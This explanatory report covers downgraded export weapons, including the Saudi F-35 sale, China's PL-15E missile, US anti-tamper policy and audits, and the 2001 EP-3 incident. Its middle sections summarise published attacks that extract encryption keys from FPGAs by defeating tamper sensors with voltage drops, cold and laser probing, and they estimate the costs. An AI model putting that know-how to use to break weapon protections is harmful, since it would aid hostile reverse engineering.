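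President Trump gave a different reason for a downgrade on 21 March 2025, when he announced that Boeing would build a new fighter, the F-47. He said that allies were already calling to ask for it, and that the United States would like to tone their versions down by about 10 percent because "someday, maybe they're not our allies". He did not explain what the 10 percent referred to, and a single percentage means little for a fighter, whose value depends on many things, such as range, radar and stealth. American officials usually justify a weaker version by the danger that a third country will get hold of it, but Trump was worried about having to fight the buyer. Foreign governments that may want the F-47 know this before negotiations begin, and some may prefer a supplier who trusts them more.

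Some export versions are better than the seller's own. In 2000 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) ordered 80 F-16s of a new type, the Block 60, and paid about $3 billion towards its development. The aircraft had a more powerful engine, a built-in infrared targeting system and a radar that steers its beam electronically, while the US Air Force's F-16s at the time still steered theirs by moving the antenna. Similarly, Saudi Arabia's F-15SA was the most advanced version of the F-15E Strike Eagle family until Qatar's F-15QA and the American F-15EX appeared, according to TWZ's *Impact Of Selling F-35s To Saudi Arabia On The Region* (2025).

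The United States kept its lead despite these sales. The US Air Force was spending its money on the F-22, a stealth fighter that Congress had barred from export, and Washington withheld the Block 60's source code. Although the UAE had the best F-16 in the world, the Americans had a better fighter. Comparing the domestic and export versions of one model can therefore be misleading. It is more useful to compare the export version with the seller's best weapon for the same job.

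### Protecting a secret or preserving a balance

A secret part is safest if it is not in the exported weapon at all. If the manufacturer only switches a feature off in software, an engineer who takes the weapon apart may still find the hardware and learn from it. A seller that wants to preserve a regional balance can be less strict, because it only needs to limit what the buyer's forces can do in a war. Switching a feature off is enough for that, provided the buyer cannot switch it on again. (The weaker AI chips that American companies have made for China are also meant to limit what the buyer can do.)

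The seller can also preserve a regional military balance without weakening the weapon, by selling fewer aircraft, requiring the buyer to keep them away from certain bases, or giving the buyer's neighbour something better. These measures would not protect the aircraft's secrets, because a foreign laboratory needs only one aircraft to study.

In 2008 the US Congress wrote Israel's "qualitative military edge" into law. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Any Saudi F-35 sale must safeguard Israel’s military edge, expert tells 'Post'*, the US government has to consider how a major arms sale in the region would affect Israel's ability to counter credible military threats with few casualties and little damage. Because the law compares Israel with its neighbours and not with the United States, an Arab state could receive a weapon as good as the American version without breaching it, as long as Israel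 had something better.

### The Saudi F-35 sale

Saudi Arabia had wanted Lockheed Martin's F-35 stealth fighter for years. The Biden administration considered selling it as part of a deal in which Saudi Arabia would normalize relations with Israel, but the talks stalled. The Saudis then appealed directly to President Trump in early 2025, according to Reuters' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026).

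On 17 November 2025, the day before Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House, Trump told reporters that the United States would sell Saudi Arabia F-35s. Israel was the only Middle Eastern country that had them. It did not oppose the sale outright but asked Washington to make it conditional on Saudi Arabia normalizing relations with Israel, according to Axios' *U.S. will sell Saudi Arabia advanced F-35 fighter jets, Trump says* (2025). An Israeli official said an F-35 could fly from Saudi Arabia to Israel in minutes. Israel was therefore likely to demand that the Saudis keep the aircraft out of their western bases, Axios reported in *Israel wants Trump to condition F-35 sale to Saudi Arabia* (2025). The Israeli Air Force was more critical than the government and told political leaders that the sale would undermine its air superiority.

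American leaders gave conflicting accounts of which version of the F-35 the Saudis would get. Trump told the crown prince that Israel would like the Saudis to receive "planes of reduced caliber", but said he thought both countries should get "top of the line". According to Middle East Eye, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said two days later that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had assured him Israel would keep its advantage, including in F-35s.

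Officials and defence experts supported Netanyahu's account in Stone (2025), *US F-35 jets to be sold to Saudi Arabia*, a Reuters report. They said the Saudi aircraft would lack superior features of Israel's fleet, including advanced weapons and electronic warfare equipment, which jams enemy radars and resists jamming. Washington could keep the Saudi aircraft inferior by restricting the software they could use. Douglas Birkey, who runs the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, also thought the Saudis were unlikely to get the AIM-260, a new American air-to-air missile with a range of more than 120 miles.

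TWZ doubted that Saudi Arabia would get a specially weakened F-35, although many readers had concluded that it would. Israel already has its own variant, the F-35I, with Israeli electronic warfare equipment and some Israeli weapons, and no other country has permission to modify the aircraft in this way. If the Saudis bought the same F-35A as other foreign customers, their aircraft would therefore still be less capable than Israel's. A special variant would also be slow and expensive to produce, because the F-35 programme depends on building nearly identical aircraft. TWZ assumed an order of about 24. The later figure of 48 slightly weakens the argument against a special variant, but it is still a small fraction of all F-35s.

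TWZ's explanation fits the officials' statements, since the officials compared the Saudi aircraft with Israel's and not with the standard F-35A. TWZ suggested two cheaper ways to widen the gap between the Saudi and Israeli aircraft. The United States could sell Saudi Arabia aircraft with the latest computers but withhold Block 4, a large upgrade that includes a new radar and better electronic warfare. It could also use software to lock some radar modes or parts of the library the aircraft uses to recognise threats. Saudi Arabia would in any case depend on American contractors, software support and spare parts to keep its F-35s flying, whereas Israel can operate its own independently for an extended period.

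Trump said in March 2026 that the sale had been approved, according to The Aviationist's *Trump Says F-35 Sale to Saudi Arabia Has Been Approved* (2026). On 17 September, the State Department formally approved a possible sale of 48 F-35As and 49 engines for an estimated $24.3 billion. The package also includes cryptographic equipment and electronic warfare support, according to Anzalone (2026), *State Department Approves Massive $24 Billion F-35 Sale to Saudi Arabia*. The sale does not depend on Saudi Arabia establishing normal relations with Israel. The Saudi fleet would be nearly as large as Israel's, which i24NEWS's *US moves ahead with $24.3 billion F-35 sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026) puts at 50 aircraft, although Israel has more on order.

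The State Department said the sale "will not alter the military balance in the region". That is hard to accept for the Saudi air force, which would gain 48 stealth fighters, and the department said in the same notice that it expected them to help deter threats. The claim is more plausible if it means that Israel would keep its lead, because Israel has flown the F-35 for about a decade and the first Saudi aircraft may be years away. In 2025 The Times of Israel expected delivery to take at least seven years.

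### The warning about China

Selling Saudi Arabia a weaker F-35 might satisfy Israel but still give away American secrets. In November 2025 The New York Times reported on a Pentagon intelligence assessment that included a warning that China could acquire the aircraft's technology if the sale went ahead. Three Democratic members of the House, Krishnamoorthi, Courtney and Norcross (2025), raised the same concern in a letter to the secretaries of defence and state, citing the growing military ties between Saudi Arabia and China, which have held joint exercises.

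More details emerged on 16 September 2026, the day before the approval. Reuters' *US approves potential $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia* (2026) summarises what the Times had learned about a report by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service. The agency's analysts had examined the Chinese military's access to Saudi bases and the kingdom's use of Chinese telecommunications equipment. They questioned whether Saudi Arabia could secure the buildings that would house sensitive F-35 systems, and whether it would keep Chinese officers away and remove Chinese equipment from those sites. American officials worried most about the aircraft's radar and surveillance technology.

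TWZ notes that software locks would do little about this because the hardware would still be there. Such a lock barely changes L, the yearly loss in the formula for expected loss. Security conditions like those the analysts discussed would instead lower p, the chance of access. With the earlier invented numbers, reducing p from 0.5 to 0.2 would cut the expected loss from $350 million to 0.2 × $100 million × 7 = $140 million. Withholding Block 4 would help in both ways, since the new radar would not be in Saudi Arabia to study and Israel could have it first.

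Strict conditions can also end a sale. The first Trump administration agreed to sell F-35s to the UAE after the UAE established relations with Israel. The Biden administration then worried about the country's ties with China, particularly its use of Huawei equipment. The Emiratis found the American safeguards too strict and suspended the talks in 2021. The United States went further with Turkey, which it had already admitted to the F-35 programme. It removed Turkey for buying the S-400, a Russian air defence system, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Says US Will Sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia*.

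### Where the sale stands

The State Department's notice of 17 September started a congressional review of about 30 days, which ended in mid-October. To block the sale, both chambers would have had to pass a resolution against it and then override the president's veto by a two-thirds majority. *Would the F-35 Address Saudi Arabia’s Air Defense Gaps?*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, called these hurdles almost impossible to overcome. Congress can still restrict the sale or attach conditions through ordinary legislation, even at the delivery stage.

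As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Congress had blocked the sale of F-35s to Saudi Arabia or that the two governments had signed a contract. The governments had not published the jets' exact configuration or the security conditions. Two Democratic senators expected a vote within days on their attempt to stop a separate civilian nuclear agreement with the kingdom, according to Zengerle (2026), *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*.

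The configuration may also change after a contract is signed. If Saudi Arabia later asks for Block 4 or for software that Washington has locked, it will be requesting an update to aircraft it already owns. Reviewers approve most such requests, although they would surely examine an advanced radar for this buyer more closely than usual. Israel's lead would then depend on these later decisions and on how quickly its own aircraft improve.

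### China's PL-15E missile

China also makes export versions of its weapons. One of them, the PL-15E, has recently been used in combat. It is the export version of the PL-15, a radar-guided missile that Chinese fighters use against distant aircraft. The PL-15E has a stated range of 145 kilometres. China has not published a range for the PL-15, but outside estimates are usually 200 kilometres or more, and some reach 300. The real difference may be smaller, because the figures may not assume the same launch conditions. A missile flies further if the pilot launches it from high altitude and at high speed towards an approaching target.

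Pakistan bought the PL-15E for its Chinese-made J-10C fighters and used it against India in a long-range air battle on 7 May 2025. Pakistan claimed to have shot down several Indian aircraft, including French-built Rafales. India later admitted losses but did not give a number. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Indian pilots had thought they were out of range because they believed the missile could reach only about 150 kilometres. Pakistani officials told the agency that the missile that hit a Rafale had come from about 200 kilometres away.

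If the Pakistani figure is right, the manufacturer may have understated the range, or the conditions may have been unusually good for a long shot. Or China may have supplied some of its own PL-15s, as unconfirmed reports claimed before the battle. Indian officials identified the wreckage they recovered as the PL-15E, which is evidence against this but does not settle what hit the Rafale. In any case, the export version's published range seems to have misled the Indian side. India may have made the kind of mistake that Suvorov attributed to Western intelligence services, but by relying on a sales brochure. This is unlikely to happen again, since Indian pilots will now assume a longer range.

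India also obtained missiles to study. People in the Indian state of Punjab found pieces of several, including a large, nearly intact section in Hoshiarpur district, and the Indian Air Force showed pictures of wreckage at a briefing on 12 May. According to later Indian press reports, the missile had no self-destruct mechanism, and government engineers examined its radar seeker and propellant for ideas to use in India's Astra missiles. India has not published the results. Asked about the wreckage, a spokesman for China's defence ministry said the PL-15E was an export product that China had often shown at exhibitions.

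His answer is reassuring for China only if the secrets are in the parts that differ. If the PL-15E has a weaker rocket motor, India has learned little about the domestic missile's motor. But if the two versions have the same seeker, Indian engineers can use the wreckage to work out how to jam both. The export version's shorter range would not prevent this, because jamming affects the seeker and not the motor. China has not disclosed how much the seekers have in common.

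## Anti-tamper: how a weapon is built to resist study

Anti-tamper protection slows down the kind of study that Indian engineers reportedly made of the PL-15E. It mostly consists of measures such as encrypting a radar's software or covering its chips with a coating that nobody can remove cleanly, and it seldom involves explosives.

### Delay rather than prevention

The Pentagon sets its anti-tamper rules in Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015). The directive defines anti-tamper as systems engineering "intended to prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information, the parts of a system that give American forces their technical advantage. This engineering should hinder the development of countermeasures, the unintended transfer of technology and the alteration of the weapon. The directive covers weapons American forces keep as well as those sold abroad, which makes sense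 because an enemy can also recover a crashed American aircraft.

The directive commits the Pentagon to deter, impede, detect and respond to attempts at exploitation. On its anti-tamper website, the Department of Defense explains that to impede an attempt is to delay it, and to respond is to take some action or impose a penalty after detecting it. In a missile, encrypted software would impede an attacker, a wire mesh under the cover could detect a drill, and a circuit would respond by erasing the keys. Deterrence depends on reputation, because a rival that expects to learn nothing from a captured missile may put its engineers to work on something else.

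The policy aims to delay study of a weapon and does not promise to prevent it. Huber and Scott (1999), an Air Force officer and an analyst who worked on the subject, wrote in *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition* that no technique is foolproof, and that designers may therefore need several layers. They judged protection by how many years of delay it provides. In their example, managers of a programme with a $50 million development budget might reasonably refuse to spend another $10 million on five years of protection, while those of a larger programme would find ten years for the same money attractive. Huber and Scott also doubted that a custom chip deserves much protection if commercial chips will match it within three to five years.

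### What each technique defends against

Encryption protects a weapon's software and chip configuration files, which are its easiest parts to copy. A guidance computer's behaviour depends on its software and often on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture by loading a file. In many designs, this file is stored in an ordinary memory chip next to the FPGA, which loads it at every start. A competent technician can copy that memory, but if the manufacturer has encrypted the file, the copy is useless without the key.

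Guessing a long key is hopeless, because every added bit doubles the number of possible keys. Huber and Scott reprinted estimates from 1997 in which a 40-bit key took two seconds to break, a 56-bit key 35 hours and a 128-bit key about 10^19 years. A computer a billion times faster would still take ten billion years to break the 128-bit key. Attackers therefore try to find the key instead of guessing it.

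One way to protect the key is to keep it in volatile memory, which holds its contents only while it has power. A small battery preserves the key while the weapon is in storage, and a circuit can erase the key instantly. If the battery dies, the weapon will not work until someone reloads the key. A key burnt permanently into the chip avoids this problem, but an attacker can search for it with the power off and without time pressure.

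*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes securing AI chips without a battery by deriving the key from physical measurements of the enclosure around the electronics. Drilling through the enclosure changes these measurements, so the device can no longer produce the right key. This works even with the power off. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that producing the key might take seconds, which is too slow against some attacks unless the device also has active sensors that react within milliseconds.

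A coating protects a chip from laboratories that try to examine it directly. Huber and Scott describe thin, opaque layers that acids and similar chemicals cannot etch away, so anyone who tries to extract or dissect the chip will probably ruin it. Encryption cannot hide the circuits that the factory built permanently into the silicon, so those need a coating. A designer who also has secrets in the memory chip alongside needs encryption too, because the coating does not stop someone from copying that chip.

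An enclosure that senses intrusion protects a whole circuit board. The simplest has a switch under the lid or a light sensor. More elaborate ones contain a fine mesh of conductors, and the device continuously measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes when a drill cuts it. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes a newer method that fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in how they travel. Researchers have used it to protect an entire server. All of these enclosures are awkward for powerful electronics, because cables and cooling have to pass through the wall. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) raises this problem for AI chips, and a fighter's radar would have it too.

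When a weapon detects tampering, it usually erases keys or other sensitive data automatically, a process called zeroization. Some components also damage themselves permanently. Huber and Scott warn that this complicates repairs, since opening a lid could set off an explosive. Since at least 2005, sellers have notified buyers of American weapons that a weapon may contain anti-tamper protection, and that it will not affect operations, maintenance or logistics as long as they follow the technical documentation. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Anti-Tamper Policy Compliance* revised the wording of this notice that year.

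### An encrypted chip under a coating

Suppose a missile's seeker can distinguish an aircraft from a decoy, and its method for doing so is in the configuration of one FPGA. The manufacturer has encrypted the configuration file, covered the FPGA with a coating and stored the decryption key in battery-backed memory inside the FPGA. A rival has acquired several of these missiles.

The rival's engineers can copy the encrypted file on the first day, but they cannot read it. The key and the decrypted configuration exist inside the FPGA while it is running, so the engineers turn to the chip. They have to get through the coating without breaking the circuits underneath or cutting off the battery power, and they will probably ruin some chips while learning how. They then have to read the key before any sensor triggers its erasure. The decrypted file only describes thousands of tiny logic elements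 and their connections, so the engineers still have to work out which elements recognise decoys.

The rival would have had to do that last piece of work even on an unprotected chip, so it does not count as delay from anti-tamper. If the engineers need six months to learn to get past the coating and a year to extract the key (invented figures), the protection gains the seller 18 months.

The key is the weak point because an engineer who has it can decrypt the copied file on an ordinary computer without touching the coating, which cuts the 18 months to almost nothing. A pilot cannot enter a password every time the missile starts, so the key has to be stored inside it. People at the factory, and perhaps at a repair depot, also have to load the key. The Pentagon's directive therefore lists a key management plan among the contents of a weapon's anti-tamper plan.

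A rival that extracts the key from one missile can learn the decoy-recognition method used in all of them, even if every missile has a different key. Separate keys do prevent the rival from using that key to read or alter the files in other missiles, including later updates.

### From the 1999 memorandum to the current directive

American policy barely addressed anti-tamper before 1999, and managers of weapons programmes had little reason to pay for it. In February of that year Jacques Gansler, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, signed a memorandum telling the armed services to use anti-tamper techniques to preserve the investment in critical technologies. Officials had to review their weapons programmes and report on each one's progress. According to Huber and Scott, the Pentagon also planned to let managers leave out anti-tamper only if they could explain how else they would deal with the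 threat.

A second memorandum followed in January 2001. The 2015 directive cancelled both and turned their instructions into standing duties. Each armed service must plan, design and test the protection of its own weapons, and people outside the programme must evaluate the result. As executive agent, the Secretary of the Air Force issues guidance for the whole Pentagon and confirms that a weapon meets the requirements before export.

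The executive agent also compares plans across the services, because if the Army and the Navy use the same secret component but the Navy protects it less well, a rival only has to obtain the Navy's weapon. Under another provision, the National Security Agency, which is responsible for military codes, confirms that a weapon's encryption is strong enough for its other anti-tamper measures.

Under the directive, officials are to use cost-effective protection, with anti-tamper "when warranted", but they disagree about when that is. In a briefing, Randy Woods, the Pentagon's director for anti-tamper, passed on a complaint from the defence industry's association that money spent protecting old technology is not available for new weapons (Woods, 2022, *Critical Program Information Identification*). A year later, he counted more than 100 official documents that use the term "critical program information",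 with several different definitions among them (Woods, 2023, *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update*).

If anti-tamper is defined too widely, engineers spend years protecting things that a rival could buy in a shop, while too narrow a definition leaves real secrets exposed. Woods said in 2022 that the Pentagon was revising the directive to make clear that anti-tamper concerns hands-on study of equipment outside American control. The published directive still has the 2015 text with small changes, the latest from December 2020.

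### One missile's way through the sales manual

To see how the rules work, suppose a friendly government wants to buy a new American air-to-air missile and the US Air Force is handling the sale.

The Air Force's engineers should have identified the critical program information while designing the missile. To do this, they divide the system into its smallest parts and look for any that exceed set thresholds for advanced capability. The seeker's method of ignoring decoys would qualify, but an unmodified commercial processor would not, nor would a target's coordinates, although these may be secret for other reasons.

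How much protection each item gets depends first on how much military advantage the United States would lose if an adversary obtained it, and on the time and resources needed to regain that advantage. The Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment* adds exposure, the likelihood that an adversary will obtain the item through battlefield loss or export. Selling a missile abroad therefore raises its risk rating even if the missile is unchanged, and a protection plan that was adequate for American use may no longer be enough.

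Engineers write the anti-tamper plan in stages, from a concept to a final version. For a new weapon, the executive agent approves the final version before the critical design review, where the detailed design is settled. Huber and Scott say that adding protection after that is extremely expensive.

When the buyer's request arrives, the Air Force checks with the executive agent that an approved plan exists. Under the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's manual, the Air Force may not make a formal offer until the executive agent has approved the plan in writing. If the missile has no plan, the programme office must submit one at least 60 days before the intended date of the offer. A release checklist from the agency puts the review earlier, before officials send the agency the package for notifying Congress of the sale. If the engineers find no critical program information, they must record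 that too.

The offer must include the cost of the protection and of maintaining it. The Air Force can then sign a contract, but it cannot ship anything until testers have verified that the protection works as planned. Testing must finish 60 days before the hardware leaves the country, and the executive agent must then state in writing that the results are satisfactory.

A missile can pass its anti-tamper review with known weaknesses. In the process Woods describes, experts review the finished design and tell the programme how much risk remains, so that officials can decide whether to accept it. The timing creates some pressure to accept, because the executive agent approves a plan on paper before the offer, but the tests may come years later, when the buyer has signed a contract and is waiting for delivery. The public cannot know how often weapons fail these tests, because the Pentagon does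 not publish the results.

### What researchers have broken

The United States acknowledges that its weapons contain anti-tamper measures but does not describe them. The best public evidence of their strength comes from academics who attack chips that anyone can buy. These results are a rough guide, because some protections are hard for academics to test. AMD, for example, normally offers its security monitor for FPGAs only to defence and aerospace customers. A weapon may also have an enclosure that the researchers' bare circuit boards lack. But a state laboratory has more money and time than a university, and it does not publish its successes.

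*SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research on hardware reverse engineering, concludes that attackers can often break or get around the encryption of FPGA configuration files. Some measure the chip's power use or radio emissions, some use light, and some exploit mistakes in the design.

In 2011 Amir Moradi and colleagues recovered all three encryption keys from a Xilinx Virtex-II Pro chip by measuring its power use during a single start and doing a modest amount of computation. The chip's designers had built in no defence against such measurements. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported that they had found an undocumented way into the Actel ProASIC3, a chip sold for military use, and had extracted the key that opened this "backdoor", as they called it. Microsemi, which had bought Actel, denied designing any way around its customers' security and said the feature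 was for factory testing.

In 2020, Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar published an attack called Starbleed, which exploited a design error in Xilinx's 7-series FPGAs to make a chip decrypt its own configuration file. The attack needed no expensive laboratory equipment. Xilinx acknowledged the flaw but could not repair the chips it had already sold, because the error was in the silicon. This is a particular problem for weapons, which often stay in service for decades with their original chips.

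Newer research has focused on the sensors that should trigger erasure. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) found that a very rapid drop in supply voltage could stop an AMD FPGA's clock, the regular pulse that drives its circuits, before the chip could erase its secrets. The erasure circuit needed that pulse to work, so the stored data survived. The researchers then read individual bits with a laser microscope of the kind chip makers use to find faults, and in a separate experiment with an instrument that measures electrical reflections.

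The laser needed about 35 minutes for one stored bit, so a 256-bit key would take a little over six days of continuous scanning. Dana, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Chypothermia*, put the rent for such equipment at a few hundred dollars an hour. At $300 an hour, the scanning would cost about $45,000. The true cost would be higher, because the attacker first has to find where the key is on the chip, and a well-protected chip splits each bit of the key into several random parts. But a government that wanted the secrets of a modern missile could easily afford even ten times as much.

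The researchers reported the problem to the manufacturers AMD and Microchip and gave them a tested remedy, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2025). AMD noted in its response, *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs*, that a well-designed application keeps keys in the exposed parts of the chip only for a limited time. This narrows the attacker's opportunity, but if the weapon has to use the key again at every start, the attacker can keep trying. Microchip listed its PolarFire SoC as affected in *PSIRT-118* (2025) and said it was still examining other products.

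The remedy was a sensor that could erase the key without waiting for the clock. In September 2026 Dana and colleagues showed that cold could defeat it. At room temperature the sensor detected the voltage drop and erased the key. In a cold chamber the sensor's circuits ran more slowly, and the key survived. The researchers confirmed this by restarting the chip and reading the key. The experiment shows that the sensor failed, but not that an outsider could have stolen the key. At much lower temperatures, they also disabled built-in sensors or clock circuits on three chips from AMD and Microchip while the stored data remained.

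A temperature alarm suits a weapon badly. A drone that flies in the Arctic may encounter −40°C, and an alarm that went off there would erase its keys in mid-flight. Designers therefore have to set the alarm below any temperature the drone might normally meet, so an attacker can work just above that threshold without triggering it. Dana and colleagues propose surrounding the sensor with small circuits that heat it when the chip gets cold. Their heater raised the core's power use from about 30 to 323 milliwatts while it was on. They also think military-grade chips, which manufacturers test over wider temperature ranges, could be more reliable, but they warn that this would not protect every chip family.

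Sensors also change with age. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) ran an FPGA at raised temperature and voltage for 535 hours to imitate long use. Readings from one type of sensor fell by 44 percent and those from another by only 2.6 percent. The chip's built-in temperature sensor stopped giving valid readings between 14 and 36 hours into the test, and no alarm went off. A designer who sets an alarm threshold on a new chip could therefore get false alarms or an alarm that comes too late. The experiment did not test whether attacks on the aged chip would succeed. Its conditions were also closer to those of a radar computer that runs for thousands of hours than to those of a missile that spends most of its life switched off in a depot.

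In February 2026 AMD confirmed another optical attack, which could recover readable configuration data from encrypted files. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) classifies the attack as outside the threat model for the 7-series chips, meaning that the company did not design them to resist it. AMD advises customers to maintain good physical security and keep their systems closed. A weapon's seller cannot do this once a foreign laboratory has the weapon, so the seller's engineers have to build the physical security into the weapon's enclosure and coating.

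They also have to do so before they know what the next attack will be. Microchip (2023) announced that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had successfully reviewed a security design flow for its PolarFire FPGAs. Two years later, the company had to list the PolarFire SoC as vulnerable to Chypnosis, a method nobody had published at the time of the review. The Pentagon's tests before export have the same limitation. Woods lists a loss of effectiveness as one reason to reassess a weapon's protection. American forces can then modify their own missiles, but fixing exported ones requires the buyer's cooperation, and any that a rival already has can't be fixed.

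## What anti-tamper costs and what captured weapons show

Congress's auditors have twice asked managers of American weapons programmes about their experience with anti-tamper protection, and the answers give a fair idea of what it costs. It is harder to find out whether it works, and much of the public evidence comes from equipment that the United States lost.

### What protection costs

In 2003 GAO interviewed officials from 17 unnamed weapons programmes. Twelve reported that their systems contained critical technologies, and the auditors chose six of these for closer study. GAO and the Pentagon had picked programmes with experience of the anti-tamper policy, then four years old, so the sample was not random. Officials gave a cost for protection in four cases.

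| Programme | Cost of protection | Delay | What officials did or feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade with a new receiver | $31 million, or 10%, added to total unit cost | none reported | feared that the largest buyer could not afford the planned number |
| Programme short of money | $56 million, or 10%, added to the budget | waiting for funds | would not start until separate funding arrived |
| Contract change | $12.5 million, plus an estimated $3,372 a unit | contributed to a six-month delay | turned down some of the contractor's $35 million of proposals |
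| Two critical technologies | $87 million, half of it for testing | possibly five years to apply | would add protection only if the system was approved for export |

Most of these figures are estimates, because officials found it hard to separate the cost of protection from ordinary development and production costs. The price per unit can matter more than the price of the design. At $3,372 each, protecting 10,000 units would cost $33.7 million, about 2.7 times the $12.5 million contract.

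Whether the protection is worth $87 million depends on how quickly the secret loses its value. With the invented numbers used earlier, each year of delay to a rival is worth $50 million, so the protection would pay for itself if it delayed a rival by 21 months. But engineers might need five years to apply it. If the export waits for them, a secret with ten useful years left will have only five when a rival can first get at the weapon. The expected loss without protection will then have fallen to 0.5 × $100 million × (5 − 3) = $100 million, so spending $87 million to avoid it would be barely worthwhile.

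Putting off protection until a foreign sale also leaves the American version exposed. One programme had just received approval to start development when the anti-tamper policy came out. Its officials thought it was already too late to add protection, so they obtained a waiver and planned to protect only the export version.

### Coatings that broke the weapon

A coating that prevents a rival's engineers from studying a chip can also stop the chip from working. In one programme that GAO examined, the team applying the coating did not coordinate with the teams working on the rest of the system. They discovered only just before production that the coating caused malfunctions, and the programme needed a temporary waiver to test the system without it.

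Another programme tried a general-purpose coating because it could not copy the techniques of a similar system. That coating caused malfunctions too. The programme office asked a national laboratory for help, but the laboratory's solution melted key components. The contractor eventually developed a new coating and other measures that worked.

A third programme needed protection for very small internal parts, but the expected completion date for that technology had slipped from 2002 to 2006. The Pentagon let the programme rely on American personnel abroad, who would guard the system and keep it in a locked room. Officials admitted that guards can be less reliable than anti-tamper protection. Guards also cannot protect a missile that the buyer's pilots carry into combat.

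Managers had trouble deciding what to protect. One said that a system had 400 critical technologies, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. Another treated a whole system as a single critical technology, which the agency divided into about 15. Other managers overlooked technologies that needed protection. One thought a weapon needed no protection because none of its critical technologies were classified, although the policy also covers unclassified ones. The programme office estimated that American forces had already lost 30 of these weapons in military operations, and the Pentagon had reported that the technology was a target for reverse engineering.

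### When only one of two systems has protection

The most serious weakness arises when two systems share a technology. An intelligence official told GAO that two armed services had used the same critical technology but only one had identified and protected it, so the other's system could have given it away. Both systems eventually received protection, but the official thought it could happen again.

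The earlier invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a rival has an independent 50 percent chance of obtaining each of two systems, and studies an unprotected one if it gets one.

- If neither system has protection, the rival has a 75 percent chance of getting at least one, and the expected loss is 0.75 × $700 million = $525 million.
- If one system has protection that adds four years, the expected loss is 0.5 × $700 million + 0.25 × $300 million = $425 million.
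- If both have it, the expected loss is 0.75 × $300 million = $225 million.

Protecting the first system saves $100 million, and protecting the second saves another $200 million. So if one manager pays for protection and a colleague in another service does not, the first manager gets only half the $200 million benefit that the same protection would bring if no other system used the technology.

In 2003 nobody was well placed to notice such mismatches. The Pentagon's executive agent for anti-tamper had two full-time staff and about $8 million a year. According to a military official, a programme office could decide it had no critical technologies without the agreement of its service's anti-tamper specialist.

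### What had changed by 2008

GAO's auditors returned in 2007 and interviewed officials from 14 programme offices, half of which were not on the Pentagon's lists of programmes considering anti-tamper protection. In January 2008 GAO reported that the Pentagon had produced a guidebook, a website, an online course and a searchable list of critical technologies. It had also paid Sandia National Laboratories to study how well various techniques worked. Managers who found nothing critical in their systems now had to ask someone else to agree. However, all of GAO's 2004 recommendations remained open.

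Shared technologies were still a problem. One office had identified critical information in its system, while the managers of a similar system in another service had identified none and planned no protection. The Navy was building a database that could reveal such cases, but the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency were not contributing to it.

Four of the five programmes with experience of choosing protection struggled to judge how much was enough. The Missile Defense Agency had developed a model for weighing a technology's importance against the risk of exploitation, but the services found it too long and complex. Managers also received contradictory intelligence about which countries were capable of reverse engineering. They did not know how long a rival would need to exploit an unprotected weapon, so they could not judge the value of delaying that rival by a few more years.

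GAO later marked both of its 2008 recommendations as implemented. The Pentagon had issued guidelines, created a two-day course and started work on a manual, which it expected to finish by October 2013. These steps may have helped managers choose protection, but they did not establish whether it worked. GAO's auditors stated in 2008 that they had not evaluated whether any programme's protection was sufficient.

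### The EP-3 on Hainan

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3E, a propeller aircraft that was monitoring Chinese communications and radar over the South China Sea. The American pilot managed to land on the Chinese island of Hainan. *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment*, a top-secret report by the U.S. Navy and the National Security Agency (NSA), describes what China could have learned from the incident. Edward Snowden obtained the report in 2013. The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China in 2001 Spy Plane Incident* (2017) adds interviews with the pilot and another crew member.

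The case is unusually informative because the aircraft carried both cipher machines designed to stay secure if captured and intelligence equipment that the crew was supposed to destroy.

The cipher machines encrypted American communications with a key that normally changed every day. The crew erased the keys from the 16 machines that stayed on board and threw out an estimated 95 percent of the sensitive keys and codebooks. Within 15 hours, American officials had replaced every key at risk except one for GPS. That key had 250,000 users, and replacing it took until 12 April. The U.S. Navy and NSA investigators rated the damage low. China had the machines, but others had already obtained the same types, and components of one type had appeared on internet auction sites.

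The crew had torn up some printed keys by hand, and American experts showed that they could piece such strips back together. If China had recorded encrypted American messages from 31 March and 1 April, it might still have been able to read some of them. The investigators thought the messages would be of little benefit to China, because it was a weekend and there had been little traffic.

The intelligence equipment fared worse. The crew had almost no training in destroying it and no proper tools. According to The Intercept, they dropped laptops, stamped on them and bent them across a chair, because the aircraft's axe was too blunt. The investigators concluded that the crew had had time to throw everything sensitive out of the aircraft. They rated the damage to tactical intelligence gathering as medium, meaning that it was significant but recoverable with concerted effort.

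China kept the aircraft for about three months and returned it in pieces. The hard drives of the two most sensitive computers were shattered inside their cases. In a laboratory, investigators repeated the crew's attempts to destroy one of these computers, and its drive was undamaged. They concluded that the Chinese had copied the drives and then smashed them. Two specialised circuit boards and a tape of Chinese naval communications were missing. Chinese engineers had also thoroughly examined a device that exploited the signals military aircraft use to identify one another. One of the computers contained source code, which could help China modify the American software for its own use.

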